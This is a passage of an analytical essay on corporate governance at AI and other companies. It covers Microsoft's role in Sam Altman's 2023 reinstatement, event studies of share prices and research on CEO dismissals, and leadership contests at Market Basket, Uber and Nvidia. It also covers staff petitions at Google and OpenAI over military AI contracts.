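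Customers could leave too. The Information reported that more than 100 of OpenAI's customers contacted Anthropic over the weekend. An enquiry takes little effort, so this shows that they were nervous but is weak evidence of how many would have switched. Nadella testified that he tried to reassure Microsoft's customers that their services would continue. Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models through Azure, so a worried business could stop dealing with OpenAI and keep using the same models. This made leaving OpenAI easier and gave Microsoft a way to profit from the departures.

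### Vetting the new directors

On Monday 20 November, Nadella told Bloomberg that Microsoft "would definitely want some governance changes", Fortune (2023) reported. The next day he, Scott and Smith texted with Altman about possible directors. Nadella rejected Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a long-serving former Amazon director. At the trial, he acknowledged objecting because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, according to GeekWire. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board the following March.

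Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. Smith called Larry Summers "so mercurial" and thought him too risky, but Summers got a seat. Nadella also pointed out that Altman had started the discussion and that OpenAI's board could have ignored his suggestions, which it had the formal authority to do. But the Microsoft executives' objections were bound to count, because Altman was negotiating his own return when he asked them whether they could "live with" the proposed board, and they had just offered to employ his whole company.

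Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the directors he suggested had a safety background. Nadella answered that he did not think safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to ensure that OpenAI "doesn't blow up". He also said he had asked the old directors for specifics and got no clear answer. That left OpenAI's largest partner to judge them mainly on how they had handled the dismissal. A supplier that depends on a company will prefer directors who keep it running, and such directors may be slow to intervene over safety.

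### What Microsoft's share price can tell

Economists often measure how investors react to news with an event study. They first estimate how a share normally moves with the market, then use that relationship to predict its return on the day of the news. The difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − return predicted from the market

The simplest version predicts that the share will move exactly as much as the market. Microsoft closed at $376.17 on Thursday 16 November 2023, the day before the dismissal. With the S&P 500 index as the market, the next two trading days look like this:

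| Date | Microsoft's closing price | Actual return | Market return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 17 November | $369.85 | −1.68% | +0.13% | −1.81% |
| Monday 20 November | $377.44 | +2.05% | +0.74% | +1.31% |

Microsoft was worth about $2.8 trillion, so its abnormal returns amounted to a loss of about $50 billion on Friday and a gain of about $36 billion on Monday. These figures alone don't show that Altman's dismissal caused the loss or that hiring him caused the gain.

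The timing makes this conclusion unreliable. OpenAI's board announced the dismissal less than an hour before the New York market closed, so most of Friday's trading happened before investors knew about it. By Monday's opening they had learned that Altman was not returning to OpenAI, that Shear was replacing Murati, and that Altman was joining Microsoft. One day's return can't show how they reacted to each of these. Returns on shares like Microsoft's also often differ from the market's by about a percentage point for no obvious reason.

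Even a clean measurement would reflect the interests of Microsoft's shareholders, which differed from OpenAI's. OpenAI was private and had no daily share price. If investors expected Microsoft to gain OpenAI's staff while keeping its licence, Microsoft's shares could rise on news that was ruinous for OpenAI. The share price also would not measure whether putting a different person in charge of OpenAI's technology would harm or benefit the public, which OpenAI's directors were supposed to care about.

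### Why boards rarely dismiss chief executives

Boards of large American companies force out only about 2 per cent of chief executives a year. In *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010), the economist Lucian Taylor built a model to explain why the rate is so low. In the model, directors learn about a chief executive's ability from the company's profits, and dismiss the executive when the expected gain from a replacement exceeds the cost of the change. The model matches the observed rate only if the average board behaves as if a dismissal costs shareholders at least $200 million.

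Taylor concluded that this mainly reflects entrenchment rather than a real cost to shareholders. Entrenchment here means that directors are reluctant to act for reasons of their own, such as friendship with the chief executive or the unpleasantness of a fight. He estimated that shareholder value would rise by 3 per cent if boards no longer behaved as if this cost existed. These estimates depend on his model's assumptions about how directors learn and what they want.

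OpenAI's board seems to have had the reverse problem. Its independent directors had no equity and few ties to the staff, so they had relatively little to lose personally by dismissing Altman. The damage to the company turned out to be enormous, because the staff and Microsoft had the power to inflict it. An independent board may be more willing to dismiss a chief executive, but its independence does not reduce the damage to the company. Independence may even lead directors to underestimate that damage, if they know few of the people who would leave.

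Researchers have also tried to measure key-person risk, the loss a company is expected to suffer if one individual leaves. Share prices after a dismissal are a poor guide to this loss, because investors also take the dismissal as a sign that something was wrong. They can infer much less of this kind from a sudden death. In *What Death Can Tell* (2014), Bang Dang Nguyen and Kasper Nielsen used sudden deaths to compare what top executives contributed with what they were paid. Executives whose deaths caused larger falls in the share price had generally been paid more. Nguyen and Nielsen estimated that chief executives keep about 65 per cent of the extra value created by their working at that particular company, and top executives in general about 71 per cent. If a chief executive adds $100 million more than a replacement would, shareholders therefore gain about $35 million, which they lose if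 the executive dies.

Investors seem to think that chief executives matter more than they used to. Timothy Quigley and two colleagues (2017) studied 240 sudden deaths of American chief executives between 1950 and 2009 and found that share-price reactions had grown markedly. Shares sometimes rise when a chief executive dies, and the researchers measured the size of each reaction regardless of direction. A larger reaction shows that investors thought the person had a larger effect on the company, whether they thought the effect was good or bad.

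None of this research estimates what Altman was worth to OpenAI. When a chief executive dies, the staff usually carry on working, so the change in share price mostly reflects the loss of one person. OpenAI's investors faced losing both Altman and the several hundred people who said they would follow him. Losing those people would probably have done much more damage than losing Altman alone, and the board might have been able to prevent some of it.

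### Were investors backing Altman or avoiding disruption?

Microsoft's conduct mostly suggests that it wanted to avoid disruption. Nadella publicly supported Murati on Friday and welcomed Shear on Sunday. At the trial, he denied demanding Altman's return and said Microsoft's role was to stabilise OpenAI, according to ABC7 News. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said Nadella had been instrumental in bringing Altman back. Both accounts can be true, because by Sunday night reinstating Altman had become the easiest way to stabilise the company. Nadella testified that a mass departure "would have been bad for OpenAI, and obviously bad for Microsoft", The American Bazaar reported.

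Investors also had reason to favor Altman personally. During negotiations in February 2021, he had told Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". A successor chosen by directors who worried about oversight might have been less eager to do that. The investors in the Forbes report reportedly wanted Altman reinstated, and Microsoft built its alternative plan around him.

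Still, Microsoft would probably have accepted a competent successor if the staff had. It had no specific evidence about Altman's honesty, and its licence and investment did not depend on his being chief executive. Nadella's Friday statement also meant he could easily have accepted a new chief executive. By failing to prepare the staff for a successor, the board therefore lost Microsoft's support too.

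### How public listings change the pressure

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 and rose to nearly $115, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion. They closed at just over $97, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

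When the board of a listed company dismisses the chief executive, the share price shows within minutes how investors have reacted, and employees can work out how much of their own wealth they have lost. Critics of the board would cite a large fall, even though it could be hard to interpret. Anthropic's shares lost about 17 per cent between their peak and that afternoon with no dispute over its leadership.

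A listing also changes what staff have at stake. Anthropic's employees could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). Employees who have already sold some shares depend less on any one sale going through, and might be more willing to listen to a board. The value of their other 90 per cent would still depend on the share price.

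Investors' votes may give them little protection. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its share sale, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. The shares held mainly by strategic business partners carry no votes, and Microsoft had none at OpenAI in 2023 either. Even without votes, a partner that supplies computing power or a large share of revenue can put pressure on the directors.

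Anthropic's employees have a special class of shares with votes on a few matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If so, staff who side with the founders in a dispute would have some formal authority and might not need to threaten to resign. Mowshowitz also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in cash. The cash would help it through a bad month, but commitments that large make it important to keep investors' confidence for years.

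The filing also lists the reputation of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks to the business (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), so investors have been warned about key-person risk. American rules require a listed company to report a chief executive's departure within four business days, but not to give the reason. A board could therefore still publish a statement as vague as OpenAI's, though shareholders could sue if they thought it was misleading.

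OpenAI is in a more awkward position because it is still preparing to list. It filed confidential paperwork in June 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In September Altman ruled out a listing that year, citing safety and alignment work, according to Stan's *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (2026). By December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027. It had also cut the amount it hoped to raise privately before then from $30 billion to at most $20 billion because investors were less interested than it had expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

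The months before a listing are probably the hardest time to remove a chief executive, because staff and early investors are waiting for a payout that a leadership crisis could delay or shrink. Altman's dismissal put the 2023 share sale in doubt in the same way, but a listing involves far more money. OpenAI now depends less on a single supplier. It signed a $38 billion deal with Amazon's cloud business in November 2025, and Microsoft has since agreed to let any cloud provider offer OpenAI's products. But OpenAI has committed to buying $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, so Microsoft still has a very large interest in who runs the company.

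## Do leadership contests at other companies show the same pattern?

At OpenAI in 2023, the staff, the largest investor and much of the press coverage ended up against the board, so we can't tell from that contest alone which of them mattered most. Four contests elsewhere help a little, because these groups took different sides in each. Market Basket, a supermarket chain in New England, removed the same chief executive in 2014 and again in 2025. Investors forced out Uber's co-founder, Travis Kalanick, in 2017. The chip company Nvidia lost its co-founder, Jensen Huang, in November 2026 and took him back 11 days later.

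None of these contests was mainly about AI safety. They can show what happens when staff, owners and the public support or resist a leader's removal, but we can learn much less from them about how employees would respond to good evidence that their leader was endangering people outside the company. Nvidia comes closest to such a case, because its board had to consider a possible risk to national security.

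### Market Basket, 2014

In 2014 Market Basket had 71 stores, about 25,000 non-union employees, and nine shareholders, all from the Demoulas family. Arthur T. Demoulas had been chief executive since 2008, but his cousin Arthur S. Demoulas led the side of the family that owned 50.5 per cent. *We Are Market Basket* (Ton, Kochan and Reavis, 2015), a case study from MIT's business school, explains that Arthur T. controlled the board only because Arthur S.'s sister-in-law voted with him, and she changed sides in 2013.

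Some shareholders had accused Arthur T. of overspending and of improper deals with companies that his relatives owned. A retired judge hired by the board investigated the deals for 18 months and rejected the charge in 2010. The complaint that he resisted oversight has better support. According to minutes of a 2009 meeting, he told the directors that it was not his style to "request and ask for permission".

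The board fired him on 23 June 2014 and brought in two outsiders to replace him. On 18 July, most of the 200 people at headquarters, the 300 warehouse workers and the 65 truck drivers walked out and stayed out for six weeks without pay. These 565 employees made up only about 2 per cent of the workforce, but hardly any goods could reach the stores without them. Store staff kept the stores open, picketed in their own time and asked customers to shop elsewhere. Within two weeks, sales had fallen by more than 90 per cent.

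The board fired eight managers it believed were the organisers. The new chief executives set deadlines for returning to work, which the strikers ignored, and held a job fair that few people attended. Seventeen Massachusetts lawmakers called for a boycott. In early August, employees, customers and politicians filled a Market Basket car park for a rally, as Maine Public's *Crowd Estimated at About 12,000 Gathers in Market Basket Rally* (2014) reported.

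Many employees were attached to Arthur T. One supervisor recalled him phoning to apologise because he would miss her mother's funeral. But they also had money at stake. Market Basket paid 15 to 20 per cent of eligible employees' wages into a profit-sharing fund, and staff feared that without him the family would sell the company and a new owner would cut pay and benefits. Customers feared higher prices. As with OpenAI's staff letter, nobody can tell how much each motive mattered. Some employees who did not take part said they were harassed, which suggests that pressure to conform also contributed.

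It took a buyout as well as the protest to put Arthur T. back in charge. On 3 August he offered to run the company while he negotiated to buy it, and the board refused, although sales had already collapsed. He returned on 27 August under a deal for his side of the family to buy the other side's 50.5 per cent for $1.6 billion. His side borrowed most or all of the money, largely against the company's property. Arthur S. had also wanted to sell for years. In 2010 he and his sisters offered the company a 36 per cent stake, but the board declined, and Arthur T. went to court to stop them selling it to anyone else.

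The walkout put heavy pressure on an owner who was already willing to sell at the right price, and Arthur T. could raise the money. Altman could not return this way, because nobody could buy control of the nonprofit that governed OpenAI.

### Market Basket, 2025

Arthur T.'s three sisters were his allies in 2014. After the buyout they owned 61.3 per cent of the company between them, while he owned 28.4 per cent. From 2019 they used their majority to elect three independent directors over his objections.

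These directors moved slowly. According to Goodwin's *There's Only One Boss* (2026), a law firm's summary of the later court ruling, they spent years trying to work with him. In August 2024 they demanded in writing that he provide budgets, seek approval for projects costing $10 million or more, let them meet senior managers, and work with them on a plan for his succession. They also told him not to celebrate the tenth anniversary of the walkout, but by their account he did. In January 2025 he pounded the table and asked the directors one by one whether they would fire him.

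That spring, two independent sources told the directors that Demoulas's deputies were preparing for another walkout. The directors also learned that he had approved a $15 million staff bonus connected with the 2014 boycott without telling them. They formed a committee without Bill Shea, a director they expected to warn Demoulas. On 27 May 2025 the committee voted unanimously to suspend Demoulas on full pay. The next day, two directors delivered letters to him and five others who were also put on paid leave, including two of his children and his closest deputies, Joseph Schmidt and Tom Gordon. The people best placed to organise a walkout therefore lost access to the company before one could begin.

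An investigation led by a former acting US attorney concluded that Demoulas had probably supported plans for a disruptive walkout. The directors, Hachigian, Collins and Keyes (2025), went further that September in their *Verified Complaint Pursuant to 8 Del. C. § 225(a)*, which accused him of directing a smear campaign through his deputies, Shea and a hired spokesperson. Demoulas maintained that the directors were agents of his sisters and had acted in bad faith. His spokesperson said he had discussed his succession with the board many times and had recommended his son and daughter.

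Employees did not repeat the 2014 walkout. *What's happening inside Market Basket?* (Chesto, *Boston Globe*, 2025) reported that two weeks after the suspensions, two of Demoulas's supporters at headquarters described the atmosphere as confusing and stressful, and one found it more hostile than in 2014. But the discontent did not spread far. By late July, Schmidt and Gordon had been out for eight weeks and the board had fired them, yet even they did not call for a boycott, according to *Latest family feud at Market Basket has customers asking what to do* (GBH News, 2025). In August, dozens of employees signed a public letter saying that Demoulas's allies did not speak for them.

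Customers were angry but mostly kept shopping. *'I would join a boycott'* (2025) reported that most of the more than 2,500 readers who answered a Boston.com poll in September said they planned to boycott the chain. But these readers chose to respond, and saying you will boycott a supermarket is much easier than doing it. The directors claimed that sales at existing stores had risen since the suspension. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but in December Salem News (2025) found one of the largest stores packed with customers.

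Thomas Kochan, who co-wrote the MIT case study, had predicted in June that a second mass protest was unlikely. He told Leung, a *Boston Globe* columnist, that a family feud over succession was "too abstract" to matter much to customers or ordinary workers. Leung pointed out that years of inflation had also made it harder for shoppers to switch to a more expensive chain. Employees also had less reason to fear a sale. They had expected one in 2014, but the new directors insisted that the company was not for sale and said its charter effectively gave Demoulas a veto over any sale.

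Fear may have kept some staff quiet. In September the board fired Sue Dufresne, who had worked there for 30 years, over what it called unauthorised and inaccurate comments to newspapers, according to Tewksbury Carnation's *Market Basket Board Fires Sue Dufresne* (2025). She stood by her comments. Her colleagues could see that they might lose their jobs if they spoke up for Demoulas. The two contests involved the same leader and much the same workforce, but too many other things changed between them for anyone to say which one prevented a second walkout.

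The board fired Demoulas on 9 September 2025 and asked Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes, to confirm that the dismissal was valid. The judge, J. Travis Laster, confirmed it on 20 April 2026. Under the "business judgment rule", a court presumes that independent directors with no personal interest in a decision acted properly, so Demoulas had to prove bad faith or a lack of care. According to NHPR's *Market Basket board had authority to remove Artie T. Demoulas, judge rules* (2026), Laster accepted that Demoulas had run the business profitably but said directors could consider more than profit.

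Laster found that the directors genuinely feared a walkout and had good reason to suspect one, so he did not need to decide whether one had really been coming. He also rejected the argument that they had tricked Demoulas by preparing in secret. Directors may not actively deceive a colleague, but they don't have to give a chief executive enough warning to block them.

The ruling settled who had formal authority, but by then the directors had run the company without Demoulas for almost 11 months, and the stores had stayed open. If the warehouses had emptied in June 2025, a favourable judgment the following April would have come far too late.

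### Uber, 2017

Travis Kalanick got much worse press than Demoulas or Altman before anyone tried to remove him. In February 2017 Susan Fowler, a former Uber engineer, published an account of sexual harassment at the company and of managers who did nothing about it. Within weeks, Google's sister company Waymo sued Uber for allegedly using stolen trade secrets, and a video showed Kalanick arguing with an Uber driver. The *New York Times* then revealed that Uber had used software to avoid officials who were trying to catch its drivers breaking local rules.

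The evidence for these stories varied. Waymo's claim was an allegation, and the companies settled the following year, while Kalanick apologised for his behaviour in the video. Uber's board asked former US attorney general Eric Holder to review the company's workplace culture, and in June it adopted all his recommendations. Kalanick, whose mother had just died in a boating accident, went on leave.

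On 20 June, five large investors led by the venture capital firm Benchmark sent Kalanick a letter demanding that he resign. The *New York Times* reported that they held about 40 per cent of the votes. Kalanick and a few allies had enough votes to resist for a long time, but he resigned the same day and kept his seat on the board.

News reports that week described a petition in which more than 1,000 employees asked for his return. Uber had between 12,000 and 14,000 employees at the time, so about 7 or 8 per cent had signed. The petition failed, and in August the board appointed Dara Khosrowshahi, who had run the travel company Expedia.

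The Uber petitioners were in a far weaker position than OpenAI's staff. Most of their colleagues had not joined them, and no company the size of Microsoft had offered them all jobs. Uber's drivers were contractors, so the cars would have kept running for a while even if many office staff had stopped work. After four months of bad news, Uber's employees also had plenty of public information about why someone might want Kalanick to leave, whereas OpenAI's board gave its staff one sentence of explanation on a Friday afternoon.

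Uber shows that investors do not always protect a successful founder. Benchmark and the other investors had a great deal of money in the company and hoped to sell their shares to the public one day, and Kalanick had come to look like a threat to the price they would get. At OpenAI, by contrast, the removal itself threatened Microsoft's investment. Investors may therefore help people who want to stop a dangerous chief executive if the danger has already begun to hurt the company's value. They will probably help less if the danger falls on outsiders or is years away.

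### Nvidia, 2026

Huang resigned on Thursday 12 November 2026 after news reports about extramarital affairs. US officials believed one of the women was a Chinese spy. Inquisitr's *Huang return petition counts Musk among 115,000-plus signers, TechCrunch reports* (2026) relayed a report that Huang had admitted to that affair four days before he resigned. Huang disputes that the woman was a Chinese asset, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). A Justice Department official has said the department has no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). There was no finding on any of this when the board took Huang back.

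By the next day, employees had left more than 1,600 comments urging Huang to return on a post in an internal suggestion box, according to Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Staff Rally For Jensen's Return In Internal Post Topping 1,600 Comments*. A public petition passed 115,000 signatures that weekend, including Elon Musk's, and later reached 175,000. Its organisers said more than 7,500 signers were current Nvidia employees, though nobody could verify this, according to Evertiq's *Open letter demands Nvidia’s board bring back Jensen Huang* (2026). By 20 November the claimed number of employees had risen to 10,000, according to Hindustan Times' *Colette Kress's leadership under strain as 10,000 ‘employees’ seek Jensen Huang's return* (2026).

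Nvidia had about 36,000 employees at the start of 2025 and has probably grown since, so even 10,000 genuine signatures would be at most 28 per cent of the staff. Some employees did not want Jensen Huang back, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk signs petition to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO*. Staff who supported the campaign seem to have signed and commented without collectively threatening to leave.

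Jensen's supporters argued that he had been unfairly accused and should return, which didn't quite fit the fact that he had resigned. TechRadar took the headline *'Jensen deserves due process, not mob justice'* from this argument. Paul Graham, who founded Y Combinator, wrote that everyone in tech thought the board had made "a huge mistake".

On 17 November the board's chair, Harvey Jones, told investors that it did not intend to bring Huang back. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell sharply that week, and that some investors worried that without Huang the company might stop supporting the many AI businesses that depend on it. On Sunday 22 November President Trump publicly called for Huang's return. The board announced his reinstatement the next morning.

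Nvidia said in its statement that the directors had voted unanimously after a series of meetings with Huang. It said they were now satisfied with his "candor and ability to lead", and that "input from senior levels of the United States government" had made them confident he posed no national security risk. Trump said he had "convinced" the board, which acknowledged only that it had received input. The timing makes his claim believable, but the meetings with Huang suggest that the directors were already reconsidering.

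The government's view was bound to count for a lot. The US government decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China, and the suspicion about the woman came from US intelligence. The board had no intelligence service of its own. Once the president and senior officials said that Huang was not a risk, the directors lost their most serious reason for keeping him out.

By midday on 23 November, Nvidia's shares had risen about 34 per cent, while the S&P 500 index had risen 5 per cent. Subtracting the market's rise, as in a simple event study, leaves an abnormal return of 29 per cent. This is far too large to be ordinary noise, but it is hard to interpret for two reasons:

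- Nvidia is a big part of the index. If it made up 8 per cent (an invented figure), its own rise would account for 2.7 of the market's 5 points. The remaining rise was partly due to the same news, so the subtraction probably understates the effect.
- The shares had just fallen. A 34 per cent rise only reverses a fall of about 25 per cent, so much of the gain may have been a recovery. It also combined relief about Huang with relief that the government had no objection to him.

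Nvidia's independent directors continued investigating the reported foreign intelligence effort after Huang came back, and he promised to cooperate. The board also set up a committee on national security and export controls and began looking for a chief compliance officer. These changes might improve oversight. But everyone at Nvidia saw the share price jump by a third because Huang returned, and any director who wants to challenge him will have to take that into account.

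### Did staff loyalty alone decide any of them?

The table sets out the main differences. The entries for the press stories are simplifications, because every contest had more than one.

| | Market Basket, 2014 | Market Basket, 2025 | Uber, 2017 | Nvidia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main grounds | Spending and resistance to oversight | Resistance to oversight, succession and a feared walkout | Workplace culture and legal trouble | Reported affairs, one a suspected security risk |
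| Preparation | A year of open conflict; outside replacements | Years of written demands; likely organisers suspended | An outside review; a joint letter from investors | An interim chief executive from inside |
| Staff mobilised | About 2% in the main walkout, plus store staff who picketed | No mass walkout | About 7–8% signed a petition | At most 28%, on unverified figures |
| Investors or owners | Majority opposed him, then sold | Majority opposed him | Five large investors opposed him | Shares fell when he left and soared when he returned |
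| Main press story | Loyal workers against greedy relatives | A family feud | A founder out of control | A spy scandal, then a campaign for "due process" |
| Ownership | Family, split 50.5 to 49.5 | Sisters 61.3%, Demoulas 28.4% | Founder and allies had many votes; the five investors about 40% | Widely spread; Huang held under 4% |
| Outcome | Returned and bought control | Stayed out; court upheld the dismissal | Resigned and stayed out | Returned after 11 days |

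The leader lost in the two contests where the most powerful owners kept opposing him, and returned in the two where they gave way or wanted him back. Staff still mattered at Market Basket, where their loyalty made it too expensive for the majority owners to hold out. Those owners agreed to sell in 2014, during a protest that had almost wiped out sales.

The 2014 contest at Market Basket is the one that staff loyalty most likely decided, but the outcome also depended on customers staying away, a family able to borrow $1.6 billion, and a cousin willing to sell. At Nvidia, employees wanted the same thing as the president, many technology executives and apparently most of the stock market, so Huang might well have returned even if the staff had said nothing. At Uber, and at Market Basket in 2025, many loyal employees wanted the leader back, but he did not return.

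So none of the four shows staff loyalty winning by itself. But Uber and the second Market Basket contest are fairly weak tests, because most employees never joined in. In a proper test, nearly all the staff would threaten to leave while investors, customers and the press backed the board. That didn't happen at any of these companies or at OpenAI.

The share of staff who take part is also a poor guide to their influence. About 2 per cent of Market Basket's employees brought it to a halt, while a much larger share of Nvidia's may have signed a petition without interrupting the business. Whether the company can run without the people who object matters more. An AI company might have an equivalent of Market Basket's truck drivers, such as a few dozen engineers who keep its largest training runs going. A board that only counts signatures could easily overlook them.

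Preparation probably helped Market Basket's directors in 2025. They had put their complaints in writing, given Demoulas months to respond, and worked out who was likely to organise a revolt. OpenAI's directors had done none of this. But Market Basket's directors also had the support of owners with 61 per cent of the shares, so it is hard to say how much the same preparation would have helped a board without such backing. The directors' tactic of suspending likely protest organisers is also dangerous, because it protects a board just as well when the board is wrong about its chief executive.

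### The removals that nobody hears about

These contests are well known because they were dramatic, which makes them a poor guide to what usually happens. This is selection bias, where the way someone picks cases makes them differ from the rest. Business schools write up walkouts by supermarket workers, but few people study cases where the board quietly replaced a chief executive and the staff kept working.

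News coverage can make removing a popular chief executive look riskier than it is, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose boards remove 100 popular chief executives. In 90 cases the staff complain but keep working, and none of those leaders returns. In the other 10 the staff revolt, and four of the leaders get their jobs back, so the true rate of return is 4 per cent. The national press covers all 10 revolts but only two of the quiet removals. A director who knew only those 12 cases would conclude that one removal in three fails, and would be much too reluctant to remove a popular chief executive.

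The real figures are unknown, but quiet removals must be fairly common. At the 2 per cent annual rate that Lucian Taylor tried to explain, 500 large American companies would have about ten forced departures a year. Very few lead to a petition that anyone outside the company remembers. Many "resignations" and "retirements" are dismissals that both sides agreed to call something else, so even careful counts probably miss some.

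Selection can also mislead in the other direction, because some boards expect a revolt and never try to remove the chief executive. Market Basket's later directors claimed that their predecessors had given in to Demoulas's bullying or willingly done what he wanted. Those later directors were not neutral, but if boards often behave like this, the removals that happen come disproportionately from companies where removal was easy. The 4 per cent in the example would then be far too reassuring for directors whose chief executive knows that the staff are devoted.

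A better study would start from a complete list of leaders who were forced out and record how many staff protested and whether the leader returned. It could then check whether these outcomes differed at companies where staff were hard to replace. It would still miss the cases that are hardest to find, in which a board discusses removing its chief executive but backs down, because the board has good reason to keep that discussion out of the minutes.

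## When do staff petitions change what an AI company does?

In 2023 OpenAI's staff wanted their chief executive back, but employees who petition an AI company more often want its executives to give something up, such as a military contract. Many joined because of the company's promises about its technology, and loyalty to those promises can bring them into conflict with their bosses. The best-known successful petition was at Google in 2018, and no later campaign has achieved as much.

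### Project Maven and the weapons pledge

In March 2018 the public learned that Google was helping the US Defense Department with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. By April, 3,000 employees had signed a letter opposing the work (Belfield 2020, *Activism by the AI Community*). That was roughly 3.5 per cent of the 85,000 or so employees at Google's parent company. The signers asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise that the company would never build technology for war. They did not threaten to resign together, but they warned that Maven would make it harder to recruit.

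Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that management held firm at first and several employees resigned in protest. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles, including a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. In October it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a far larger Pentagon cloud contract.

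The staff very probably changed the decision on Maven, because executives had defended the contract until employees objected to it. But the contract was also cheap to give up. Press reports at the time put its initial value at about $9 million, although Google hoped for much more later. The staff deserve less credit for JEDI, because Google said not only that it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles, but also that it lacked some of the required government certifications.

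Google removed the weapons pledge from its public website in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Executives who adopt a policy under pressure can usually withdraw it once the pressure has gone. Some of Google's employees saw this problem early. In August 2018, while colleagues were protesting about a censored search engine for China, two employees wrote that fighting one project at a time was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole" (quoted in Belfield).

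Google also made the next campaign harder to organise. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that the company cracked down on internal communication afterwards, closing many mailing lists and its internal social network.

### The protest over Timnit Gebru

When Gebru left Google in December 2020 after the dispute over her paper, about 2,700 employees, or about 2 per cent of the staff, signed a public letter of protest, many by name. Several thousand academics and other outsiders signed too. The signatories wanted the managers involved to explain why they had rejected the paper, and Google to commit more firmly to research integrity.

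Pichai apologised that Gebru's departure had made some employees doubt their place at Google, and promised a review. In February 2021 the company announced new procedures for reviewing research and handling sensitive departures. Gebru did not return, and Google dismissed her co-author, Margaret Mitchell, on the day it announced the procedures.

Google gave the signers changes in procedure, which they had little means of checking. Reversing the original decision would have cost almost no money, but senior managers would have had to admit that they had treated a critic badly. The signers' demands also made it easy to offer something less, because it is much harder to tell whether a company has become more committed to research integrity than whether it has renewed a contract.

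### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, while also negotiating with Google and OpenAI, threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or use emergency powers to make it hand over its technology. Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to refuse the same two uses.

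They argued that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, and that this would work only if nobody knew where the others stood. They expected that if staff at both companies used the letter to state their position openly, their leaders would find it easier to hold out together.

The organisers verified signers but let them stay anonymous (Lee, 2026). Roughly half had withheld their names when Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* counted about 450 signers. On Friday 27 February, 176 people from Google and 47 from OpenAI had signed. The next day the totals were 573 and 93, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*. Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 signatures by 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*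 put the total at nearly a thousand.

The signatories were a small share of staff at both companies. Google had about 187,000 employees, so less than half of 1 per cent had signed. Nearly 100 people signed at OpenAI, which would be 1 to 2 per cent if it employed 5,000 to 10,000 people at the time. Most Google employees don't work on AI, so the share among its AI researchers must have been higher. The Decoder reported that more than 100 of Google's AI staff wrote separately to Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, who had expressed support for Anthropic's position.

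The campaign was already too late at OpenAI. Sam Altman had said publicly that week that OpenAI would also refuse to let its models run autonomous weapons. But at the time he was negotiating his own agreement with the Pentagon, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site relaying *The Atlantic*. He announced the deal within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing.

OpenAI agreed to let the military put its models to "all lawful use". Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Nolan that the contract seemed to include some guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance. But OpenAI published only a small part of the text, and other clauses might undercut the guarantee. Customers boycotted ChatGPT, staff objected, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, left. Altman then apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI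 would renegotiate parts of it. All this happened within days, so nobody can tell how much the staff letter contributed, though the loss of customers probably mattered at least as much.

Google reached its own agreement in late April, covering "any lawful purpose". It states that the technology "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to respect these limits. Bullock read the agreement as also requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful.

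By then, hundreds of employees had signed another letter, asking Pichai to refuse all classified military work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). The number of signatories later reached about a thousand, only around 0.5 per cent of the staff. Google kept the deal and told employees in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military. One researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, said many colleagues did not know the contract existed because management had never clearly announced it.

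Google's executives could see that after Anthropic refused, the Pentagon had told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products and had labelled the company a supply chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld that label, although a court in California had struck down a parallel one, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted terms like Google's. The letter's theory may have been sound, but it depended on the companies' executives acting together, and OpenAI's had reached a deal before most people signed the letter.

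### "Pacing the Frontier"

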